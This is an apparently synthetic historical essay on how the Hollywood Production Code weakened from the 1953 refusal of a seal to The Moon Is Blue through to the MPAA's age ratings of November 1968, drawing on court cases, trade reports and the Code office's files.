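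By January 1954 *The Moon Is Blue* had played in almost 3,500 theatres in the United States and Canada. The United States alone had about 18,000 theatres in 1945, so roughly four-fifths had probably not shown it after six months. Some would have shown it later, and others might never have wanted a talkative adult comedy. Still, the number fits what *Censorship and Self-Regulation* reports from the film historian Tino Balio, who found that many theatres shut the film out but that it broke records where it played. The refusal of a seal may still have hurt the film, but its high earnings show that extra customers in some theatres more than made up for whatever it lost in others.

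### Bans and court cases

The state censorship boards of Maryland, Ohio and Kansas banned The Moon Is Blue, while four others approved it. In Birmingham, Alabama, the police chief cut a scene set in a taxi and barred anyone under 21. Police in Jersey City seized a print and arrested the theatre's owner. A grand jury declined to indict, but the police kept threatening theatres, and by March 1954 the producers had stopped trying to show the film in the city.

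In December 1953 Judge Herman Moser of Baltimore overturned Maryland's ban on *The Moon Is Blue*, remarking that "if the Production Code were law it would be plainly unconstitutional". He meant that a state censor could not enforce such rules, though the MPAA still could.

The Kansas case took longer. According to Today in CLH's *Can We Say “Virgin”?*, the state board had complained of "too frank bedroom dialogue" and "many sexy words", so the legend about forbidden words fits the Kansas censors better than Breen. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the ban. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision on 24 October 1955 in *Holmby Productions v. Vaughn*, and rejected a state standard that covered films "such as tend to debase or corrupt morals". By then the film had been out for more than two years, so the ruling cannot explain its success.

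### The Man with the Golden Arm

Preminger's next film to be refused a seal broke a much clearer rule, the Code's ban on films about drug addiction. It was based on Nelson Algren's novel *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about an addict who deals cards for a living. TCM's *The Man with the Golden Arm* reports that in March 1950 Breen advised another producer to drop the book because addiction was basic to the story. His office also warned that the Legion would condemn the film.

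Preminger bought the rights to *The Man with the Golden Arm* in 1955 and cast Frank Sinatra. United Artists had more at stake than it had with *The Moon Is Blue* in 1953. It had invested about $1 million, and its contract allowed it to withdraw if the film failed to get a seal. But in November 1955, after seeing a rough cut and before the Code office had ruled, the company announced that it would release the film. Several theatres booked it in advance.

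The office refused the seal in early December. On 6 December the MPAA's board upheld the refusal and declined to change the drug rule. United Artists, which had rejoined the association after *The Moon Is Blue*, resigned again the next day. (TCM gives the year as 1956, but the film opened in New York on 15 December 1955.) The Legion did not support the Code office this time and gave the film a B.

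In January 1956 the New York Times reported that Loew's and other large chains were also showing *The Man with the Golden Arm* despite the refusal. Loew's had still not fully separated its theatres from MGM, so a chain tied to an MPAA member was showing a film that the MPAA's board had refused a month earlier. This counts against the argument that theatres had to leave their studios before they would ignore the seal. Loew's had the same tie when it turned down *The Moon Is Blue* in some regions in 1953. By 1956 that film had made a profit, and the new one starred Sinatra and had not been condemned by the Legion. Any of these differences could explain the change, and the milder rating probably mattered, given Fox West Coast's reason for refusing the earlier film.

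Public censors still had some power over the film. Maryland's board objected to a scene of less than two minutes. FilM Suits' *The Man with the Golden Arm* describes Sinatra's character rolling up his sleeve and tying a necktie around his arm before an injection. United Artists went to court and won. In New York, a company representative told Motion Picture Daily (1955) that the state had approved the film "as submitted". But according to TCM, Preminger had shortened the drug scene at the state censors' insistence and made the same cut in every print. Both accounts can be true if he made the cut before the formal submission. In that case New York's censors changed what audiences saw across the country, which the Code office had not done by refusing a seal.

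United Artists later called the film's box-office results "spectacular". Its domestic rentals were a little over $4 million, about four times the company's investment, according to an unconfirmed figure.

### Publicity and the choice of films

The two films' success is hard to interpret because the refusal of a seal helped advertise them. United Artists sold *The Moon Is Blue* as "the picture everyone is talking about", and people in Memphis, where it was banned, drove out of town to see it. According to a 1961 New York Times article cited by TCM, publicity from the censorship disputes contributed to the success of *The Man with the Golden Arm*.

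Hughes released *The French Line*, a 3-D musical with Jane Russell, without a seal in 1954, and the Legion condemned it. Father Little admitted in his annual report that the condemnation had, if anything, helped the film. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin's *The Censorship Story* (1954) reported that a film playing without a seal, apparently this one, had broken box-office records. This advantage depended on refusals being rare, because few newspapers would have written about each film if a dozen studio films a year had opened without seals.

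The films were also unusually good commercial prospects. *The Moon Is Blue* came from a play that had run for more than two years, and *The Man with the Golden Arm* from a prize-winning bestseller. A distributor had little reason to leave the MPAA for a film it expected to fail, so few weak films were released without a seal. This makes it hard to tell how much a refusal reduced a film's earnings when the public wasn't curious about it.

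*Baby Doll* (1956) had a seal but received a C from the Legion. Its director, Elia Kazan, said that Cardinal Spellman's attack hurt the film and that it never made a profit, according to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*. The historian Gregory Black suggests it may simply have been a mediocre film. Together, the three films suggest that a seal was neither necessary for a hit nor much protection against a Catholic campaign. But they had different stars and subjects, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the seal from that of the Legion's rating. The bookings are better evidence than the profits, because they show that by 1956 large chains would take a film that had been refused a seal if they expected it to sell.

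### The 1956 revision and the seals of 1961

The MPAA was slow to respond. After *The Moon Is Blue*, the producer Samuel Goldwyn asked it to modernise the Code, warning that more producers would otherwise bypass it. Eric Johnston, the association's president, asked him for detailed proposals, and nearly two years later the board was still defending the drug ban. In January 1956, when Loew's was already showing *The Man with the Golden Arm*, Johnston appointed a committee to review the Code.

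The association announced the revised Code on 11 December 1956:

- Films could now deal with drug addiction, abortion and childbirth, within limits. The revision also relaxed the rules on prostitution and kidnapping.
- The ban on sexual relationships between black and white characters disappeared.
- The rule against brutality became stricter, and now covered detailed or prolonged scenes of violence and torture.
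- "Sex perversion", the Code's term for homosexuality, remained forbidden.

In February 1957, The Harvard Crimson's *Movies and Morals* attributed the changes to the Code to the success of films without a seal, including the British film *I Am a Camera*. The timing supports this explanation for the new drug rule. *A Hatful of Rain* (1957), a Fox film about an addict, was the first to benefit from that rule. The explanation does not account for the stricter language on brutality, which followed Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency and pleased their chairman, Estes Kefauver.

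Both of Preminger's films received seals in June 1961. A trade paper credited the 1956 revision. That explanation makes more sense for *The Man with the Golden Arm* than for *The Moon Is Blue*, since none of the main changes concerned comedies about seduction. According to the Code office's file, Geoffrey Shurlock had made the initial decision against *The Moon Is Blue* in 1953. He now said that the office had been mistaken. Breen later said that "we're entitled to one mistake every few years".

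United Artists had applied for the seals because it wanted to re-release the films and sell *The Man with the Golden Arm* to television. The company had twice left the MPAA to release films without a seal, but in 1961 it still thought one was worth having.

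## Films approved against the written rules, and the end of the Code

A seal was still worth having in 1961, but it had become much easier to get. Joseph Breen had gradually handed his work to his deputy, Geoffrey Shurlock, an English Protestant, before the MPAA announced Breen's retirement on 15 October 1954. Both men wanted to protect the industry from outside criticism, but according to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, Breen also had a moral agenda, while Shurlock was a pragmatist. "We were in the business of granting seals," Shurlock told an interviewer in 1970. The historian Thomas Doherty quotes the remark in his introduction to *Hollywood and the Production Code* (Primary Source Media, 2006), a guide to a microfilm edition of the Code office's files.

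Under Breen, a film could show sin if the story supplied what the office called "compensating moral values", such as punishment for the guilty. Shurlock kept the principle but applied it less strictly. In the mid-1950s he called for a more modern view of how films should deal with wrongdoing, based on "common sense and sound psychological dicta". In 1959 he told *Look* magazine that the office could approve any subject except homosexuality, as long as a "moral conflict" gave it a proper frame.

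The office's files show how this worked in particular cases. They cover more than 19,500 film properties that producers submitted, according to the Online Archive of California. Hundreds of these projects were never finished, and none of those are in the microfilm edition, a selection of 500 files. There is no file for a story that a producer dropped without consulting the office, and Doherty warns that the files omit deals made in conversation. They are therefore better evidence of how the office handled difficult projects than of how many films the Code prevented.

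### Tea and Sympathy

Robert Anderson's play *Tea and Sympathy*, a Broadway hit in the autumn of 1953, is set in a New England prep school. The other students ridicule eighteen-year-old Tom because he avoids team sports, likes folk music and plays the female lead in the school play. Laura, the wife of his housemaster, defends him. When the school seems about to expel him, she sleeps with him once to give him confidence in his manhood. She also realizes that her husband is attracted to boys, though he has never acted on it.

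Martin Quigley, who had helped write the Code, warned Breen in 1953 that the play might be a "major problem". The Code barred films from even implying homosexuality. It also required films to show adultery as wrong, and in this story adultery rescues the boy. Quigley saw no way to change that. Breen sent two of his staff, Shurlock and Jack Vizzard, to New York to see the play, and they agreed with Quigley.

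They then gave the same answer to Samuel Goldwyn, Columbia, MGM, Warner Bros., Fox and Paramount, who all asked about the play. At a meeting on 29 October 1953, Dore Schary of MGM suggested that Tom could prove himself by defending Laura from her husband instead of sleeping with her. Vizzard's memo shows some interest in the idea, but he and Shurlock were still worried about both objections.

Anderson, now working with Schary, submitted an outline for the film on 13 January 1955. Shurlock rejected it on 25 March, again on both grounds, after an unusually long delay. Schary complained to Eric Johnston, the MPAA's president, and scheduled an appeal to its board. Shurlock told Johnston that he saw "no solution", but resumed negotiations and approved the script in August.

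| Objection | What the script changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Dropped the word "queer" and Laura's discovery about her husband | The suspicion that Tom is homosexual |
| Adultery as the solution | Added a scene in which an older Tom finds a letter from Laura calling their encounter wrong | Laura's seduction of Tom, with a cut after one kiss that leaves no doubt about what follows |

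The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that Shurlock compromised because he feared losing his authority. The British film *I Am a Camera* had opened without a seal in mid-1955. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* adds that Otto Preminger and United Artists had announced plans to release *The Man with the Golden Arm* without one, but TCM dates the company's announcement to November, three months after Shurlock compromised. The pending appeal may have mattered as much, since the board could have overruled him.

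The Legion of Decency was harder to satisfy. When its reviewers saw the finished film in August 1956, Father Thomas Little wanted Laura's letter to condemn adultery more strongly, and MGM brought back Deborah Kerr, who played Laura, to record a new version. Little was still unhappy, but a special panel of reviewers and the bishop who supervised the Legion had mixed reactions, and the Legion did not condemn the film.

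A few months later, the MPAA revised the Code but kept its ban on "sex perversion", even though the office had approved a film about a boy's suspected homosexuality while that ban was in force. Thomas Pryor of the New York Times expected the revision to make little difference to what audiences saw, because the office was already interpreting the old Code more and more liberally.

### The seal for Some Like It Hot

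Billy Wilder's comedy *Some Like It Hot* (1959) is about two musicians who witness a gangland killing and hide from the killers by dressing as women. Two letters transcribed on the blog page *For Lord's Sake, don't let those bulbs stick out* (2022) contradict both the common claim that the film came out without a seal and the less common one that the Legion condemned it.

Little, by then a monsignor, wrote to Shurlock on 5 March 1959 that the Legion had given the film a B. He said it had "bordered on condemnation" and had caused the Legion more concern than any other of the "Code Seal pictures" reviewed since December 1957. He objected to the costumes, to dialogue that he called "outright smut", and to what he took as clear hints of homosexuality and lesbianism. The letter dates the rating to 12 March, a week after Little wrote, perhaps because the Legion planned to publish the rating then.

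Shurlock replied on 18 March without citing the Code. He had read eight trade reviews, two of them in Quigley's own publications, and found "nothing but praise for it as a hilariously funny movie". He pointed out that men had dressed as women on stage without offence in *Charley's Aunt*, and that Shakespeare had used similar disguises. He declined to defend two of Marilyn Monroe's costumes.

The film's certificate number alone does not prove that the office approved it. *MPPDA / MPAA Certificate Numbers* (Bennett, 2025) lists the film as number 19281, but most of the list's entries are unverified, according to Bennett. The office also assigned numbers before it approved films, according to the Margaret Herrick Library's *Motion Picture Association of America certificate books*. The library holds the original stubs, which carry stamped approval dates, so the stub for 19281 should show whether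 the office approved the film. The American Film Institute's catalogue essay, quoted in The Marilyn Report's *'Some Like It Hot' in the AFI Movie Club*, draws on both letters and does not mention a refusal. The letters are the best evidence, because Little was writing to the man who would have refused the seal and had no reason to pretend that the film had one.

The Code office approved *Some Like It Hot*, so its popularity, unlike that of *The Moon Is Blue*, is not evidence of whether theatres would book an unapproved film. It does show how much the office had relaxed its standards. Six years after Breen refused *The Moon Is Blue* for taking seduction lightly, Shurlock defended this much bawdier farce to the Legion by citing its good reviews.

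Little still hoped that his comments would act as a "stop gap in future decisions", but they evidently did not. Doherty lists *Psycho* and *The Apartment*, both from 1960, among films that could not have earned a seal a few years earlier. In 1963 Shurlock told Variety, "There are now no taboos on subject matter."

### The Pawnbroker and Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?

The Code still had rules about what a film could show and what its characters could say. Sidney Lumet's *The Pawnbroker*, about a concentration camp survivor who runs a pawnshop in New York, showed bare breasts, and Shurlock refused it a seal. In 1965 the MPAA's board exempted the film on appeal, reportedly by six votes to three. The ban on nudity stayed in the Code, but producers now knew that the board would make exceptions for a serious film.

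Warner Bros. tested the rules on language the following year with *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, from Edward Albee's play. A history professor and his wife, played by Richard Burton and Elizabeth Taylor, drink through the night and abuse each other in front of a younger couple. The screenwriter, Ernest Lehman, kept most of Albee's language. The disputed words included "screw", "son-of-a-bitch" and "hump the hostess". According to Mid Century Cinema, Shurlock ruled the finished film "unacceptable".

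Jack Valenti, an aide to President Johnson, became president of the MPAA in May 1966, and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* opened in June. In *How It All Began*, his history of the ratings, Valenti describes a three-hour meeting at which he and the association's general counsel, Louis Nizer, negotiated with Jack Warner and his chief aide. They agreed to remove "screw" and keep "hump the hostess". Mid Century Cinema adds that "son-of-a-bitch" stayed too. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversy, a first-time director and combustible stars* (2016) describes a fight over each use of profanity. If that is accurate, Warner won nearly all of those fights.

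Valenti doesn't mention the appeal, and Doherty says only that the board overruled Shurlock, without mentioning the meeting. The two accounts are consistent if the meeting settled the wording and the board then formally approved it. The board seems to have accepted that the film broke the Code and exempted it as a special case, as it had done with *The Pawnbroker*. Shurlock could still apply the written rules, but a studio with a prestigious film had good reason to appeal his decision.

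Warner also offered something new in return, having labelled the film "For adults only" and told theatres that their contracts would restrict admission. The advertisements in Warner Bros.'s publicity book, *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966), announced that no one under 18 could enter without a parent. Jack Warner argued that a watered-down version of an adult play would please neither children nor adults. The Legion agreed that the film was suitable for adults and passed it with reservations, again proving more lenient than the Code office had been in its first ruling.

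The studios had long insisted on a single version of each film for all ages, but Warner kept Albee's play almost intact by giving up part of the audience. The film had two of the most famous actors in the world, an advantage few others shared, so Warner could afford to sell fewer tickets to teenagers.

### The 1966 Code and Blow-Up

Valenti disliked the meeting with Warner. He wrote that it "seemed wrong that grown men should be sitting around discussing such matters", and he expected more such crises. Later in 1966 the MPAA replaced the Code with a much shorter one. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* describes the change as a loosening of the rules, with a new label, "Suggested for Mature Audiences", for franker films.

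The label was only advice, so a child could still buy a ticket. Valenti came to think it was like putting a red light on a film, which warned some people away and attracted others, according to BetaNews' *Jack Valenti* (2007). The label also gave parents little help, since it did not separate a film that might bore a twelve-year-old from one that might upset him.

Within months, the new Code failed to stop MGM from releasing a film without a seal. Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up*, about a London photographer who may have photographed a murder, contained nudity. The Code office refused it a seal, and Valenti backed the decision, but MGM released it through a subsidiary. Carleton College's *The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) Production Code Administration Files Collection* lists the office's file on the film under the name Premier Productions.

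Valenti called this the first time that a major distributor had marketed a film with nudity. That may be right, because *The Pawnbroker* came from a small company, the Landau Releasing Organization. But Columbia had already tried the tactic of using a subsidiary in 1957, with a Brigitte Bardot film. Although the MPAA had loosened its rules and created a label for adult films by 1966, one of its most important members still preferred to avoid its decision. Valenti saw that MGM was flouting the members' agreement, but he does not mention any penalty in his account.

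### The Supreme Court and the Dallas film board

In 1965 Dallas created a board of nine unpaid members to decide which films were "not suitable for young persons", meaning anyone under 16. A theatre needed a special licence to show such a film, and faced a fine of up to $200 if it knowingly admitted a child who came without a guardian. The board classified *Viva Maria*, a comedy distributed by United Artists, as not suitable without giving reasons.

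The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), and Nizer, the MPAA's lawyer, argued for United Artists. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion shows how loosely the system had worked. Two board members admitted that the film's alleged "sexual promiscuity" was implied and depended on the viewer's imagination. The trial judge banned unrestricted showings because "two or three features" seemed unsuitable to him, and he said he was too busy to make the formal findings the lawyers requested.

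On 22 April 1968 the Court struck down the ordinance by eight votes to one. Dallas had never defined "sexual promiscuity", and it had told its board to ask whether a film made such conduct seem "profitable, desirable, acceptable" or praiseworthy, wording that could mean almost anything. Marshall wrote that a vague rule was unconstitutional even if it classified films instead of banning them, and even if its purpose was to protect children.

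But on the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a state law against selling minors sexual material that adults had a right to buy. Marshall explained in a footnote that New York, unlike Dallas, had defined "harmful to minors" narrowly, using the Court's own tests for obscenity. A city that adopted New York's definition could probably keep children out of some films, but it would have much less freedom to restrict films for violence or bad behavior than Dallas had claimed.

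Valenti later wrote that the Court had upheld the power of states and cities to keep children from books and films that adults could see. This combines two separate cases, since *Ginsberg* was about magazines and Dallas lost the film case. But he had reason to worry that the industry might again face different rules in every city, the problem that had led it to regulate itself. The Court had heard that other places were using the Dallas ordinance as a model, and Marshall observed that whatever Dallas could lawfully do, other cities and states could do too. Dallas also kept its film board, the last in the country, which Valenti urged the city to close in a letter, apparently from the early 1990s, now in the MPAA's archive.

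### The ratings of November 1968

Theatre owners had been the main opponents of age ratings. They called classification a form of censorship, but a *Variety* editorial said their real concern was "loss of revenue". Teenagers went to the cinema more often than their parents, so a theatre that turned them away lost some of its best customers. Britain and France already had age ratings, and the Legion and the *Green Sheet*, an MPAA-sponsored guide for parents, published advisory ratings. The MPAA studied a system of its own in 1959, then did nothing for several years.

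After the April 1968 rulings, theatres that refused ratings might still have to restrict admission, because a city could impose its own limits and fine them for mistakes. This probably made an industry system more attractive to theatre owners, though Valenti does not explain why they changed their minds. He began talks with the president of their national association within weeks of the rulings. Over the next five months he spent more than 100 hours meeting theatre owners, film importers, and groups that included the Hollywood guilds, critics and religious organisations. The MPAA announced the ratings in October, and they took effect on 1 November.

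| Rating | Who could attend | Could it have a seal? |
|---|---|---|
| G | Everyone | Yes |
| M | Everyone, with parents advised to use discretion | Yes |
| R | Under-16s only with a parent or adult guardian | Yes |
| X | Nobody under 16 | No |

The age limit for R films was two years lower than the one Warner had set for *Virginia Woolf*, and theatres could still sell tickets to families. Companies outside the association could skip the review and rate their own films X.

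The MPAA's *Motion Pictures Rating System* (1968) formally kept the Code, presenting the ratings as an extension of it and retaining a list of standards, but these were now very general. Films had to treat "sex aberrations" with "restraint and care", whereas the 1956 Code had banned the subject. The X rating mattered more, because it gave films that failed the standards a recognised place in theatres. A studio no longer had to cut such a film or release it through a subsidiary to avoid association with it.

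Valenti wrote that he had hated the Code from his first day for its "odious smell of censorship" and had meant to "junk it at the first opportune moment". But in 1966 he oversaw a new version of the Code and supported the refusal of *Blow-Up*. He may have been waiting for a better opportunity, but he also wrote his account after the ratings had succeeded. According to its own archive, the MPAA was already looking for other ways to inform audiences by 1965, before Valenti arrived.

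The MPAA (2018) said in its anniversary statement that the ratings offered an alternative to government censorship and were "designed first and foremost to help parents". The 1968 document supports both claims, since it condemns classification by governments and calls parents "the arbiters of family conduct". The timing better supports the claim about censorship, because parents had wanted guidance for years but the talks that produced the ratings began just after the Court's decisions.

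Historians give Valenti a smaller role. Doherty accepts that Valenti was determined to scrap the Code, but describes Shurlock's whole tenure as a long retreat and the Code office as "defunct in all but name" by 1968. *The Rise of the Rating System* attributes the decline to court rulings, foreign films, television, more liberal public attitudes and films such as *The Pawnbroker*. Those causes explain why the Code was weak, but most of them had existed for more than a decade, so Valenti better explains why it ended when it did.

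*The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* disputes the idea that the ratings ended industry censorship. It calls the seven members of the ratings board "censors" and estimates that they affected close to half of American commercial films. Stephen Farber, a former intern for the board, found that distributors had re-edited almost a third of the films produced in 1969 to get the rating they wanted.
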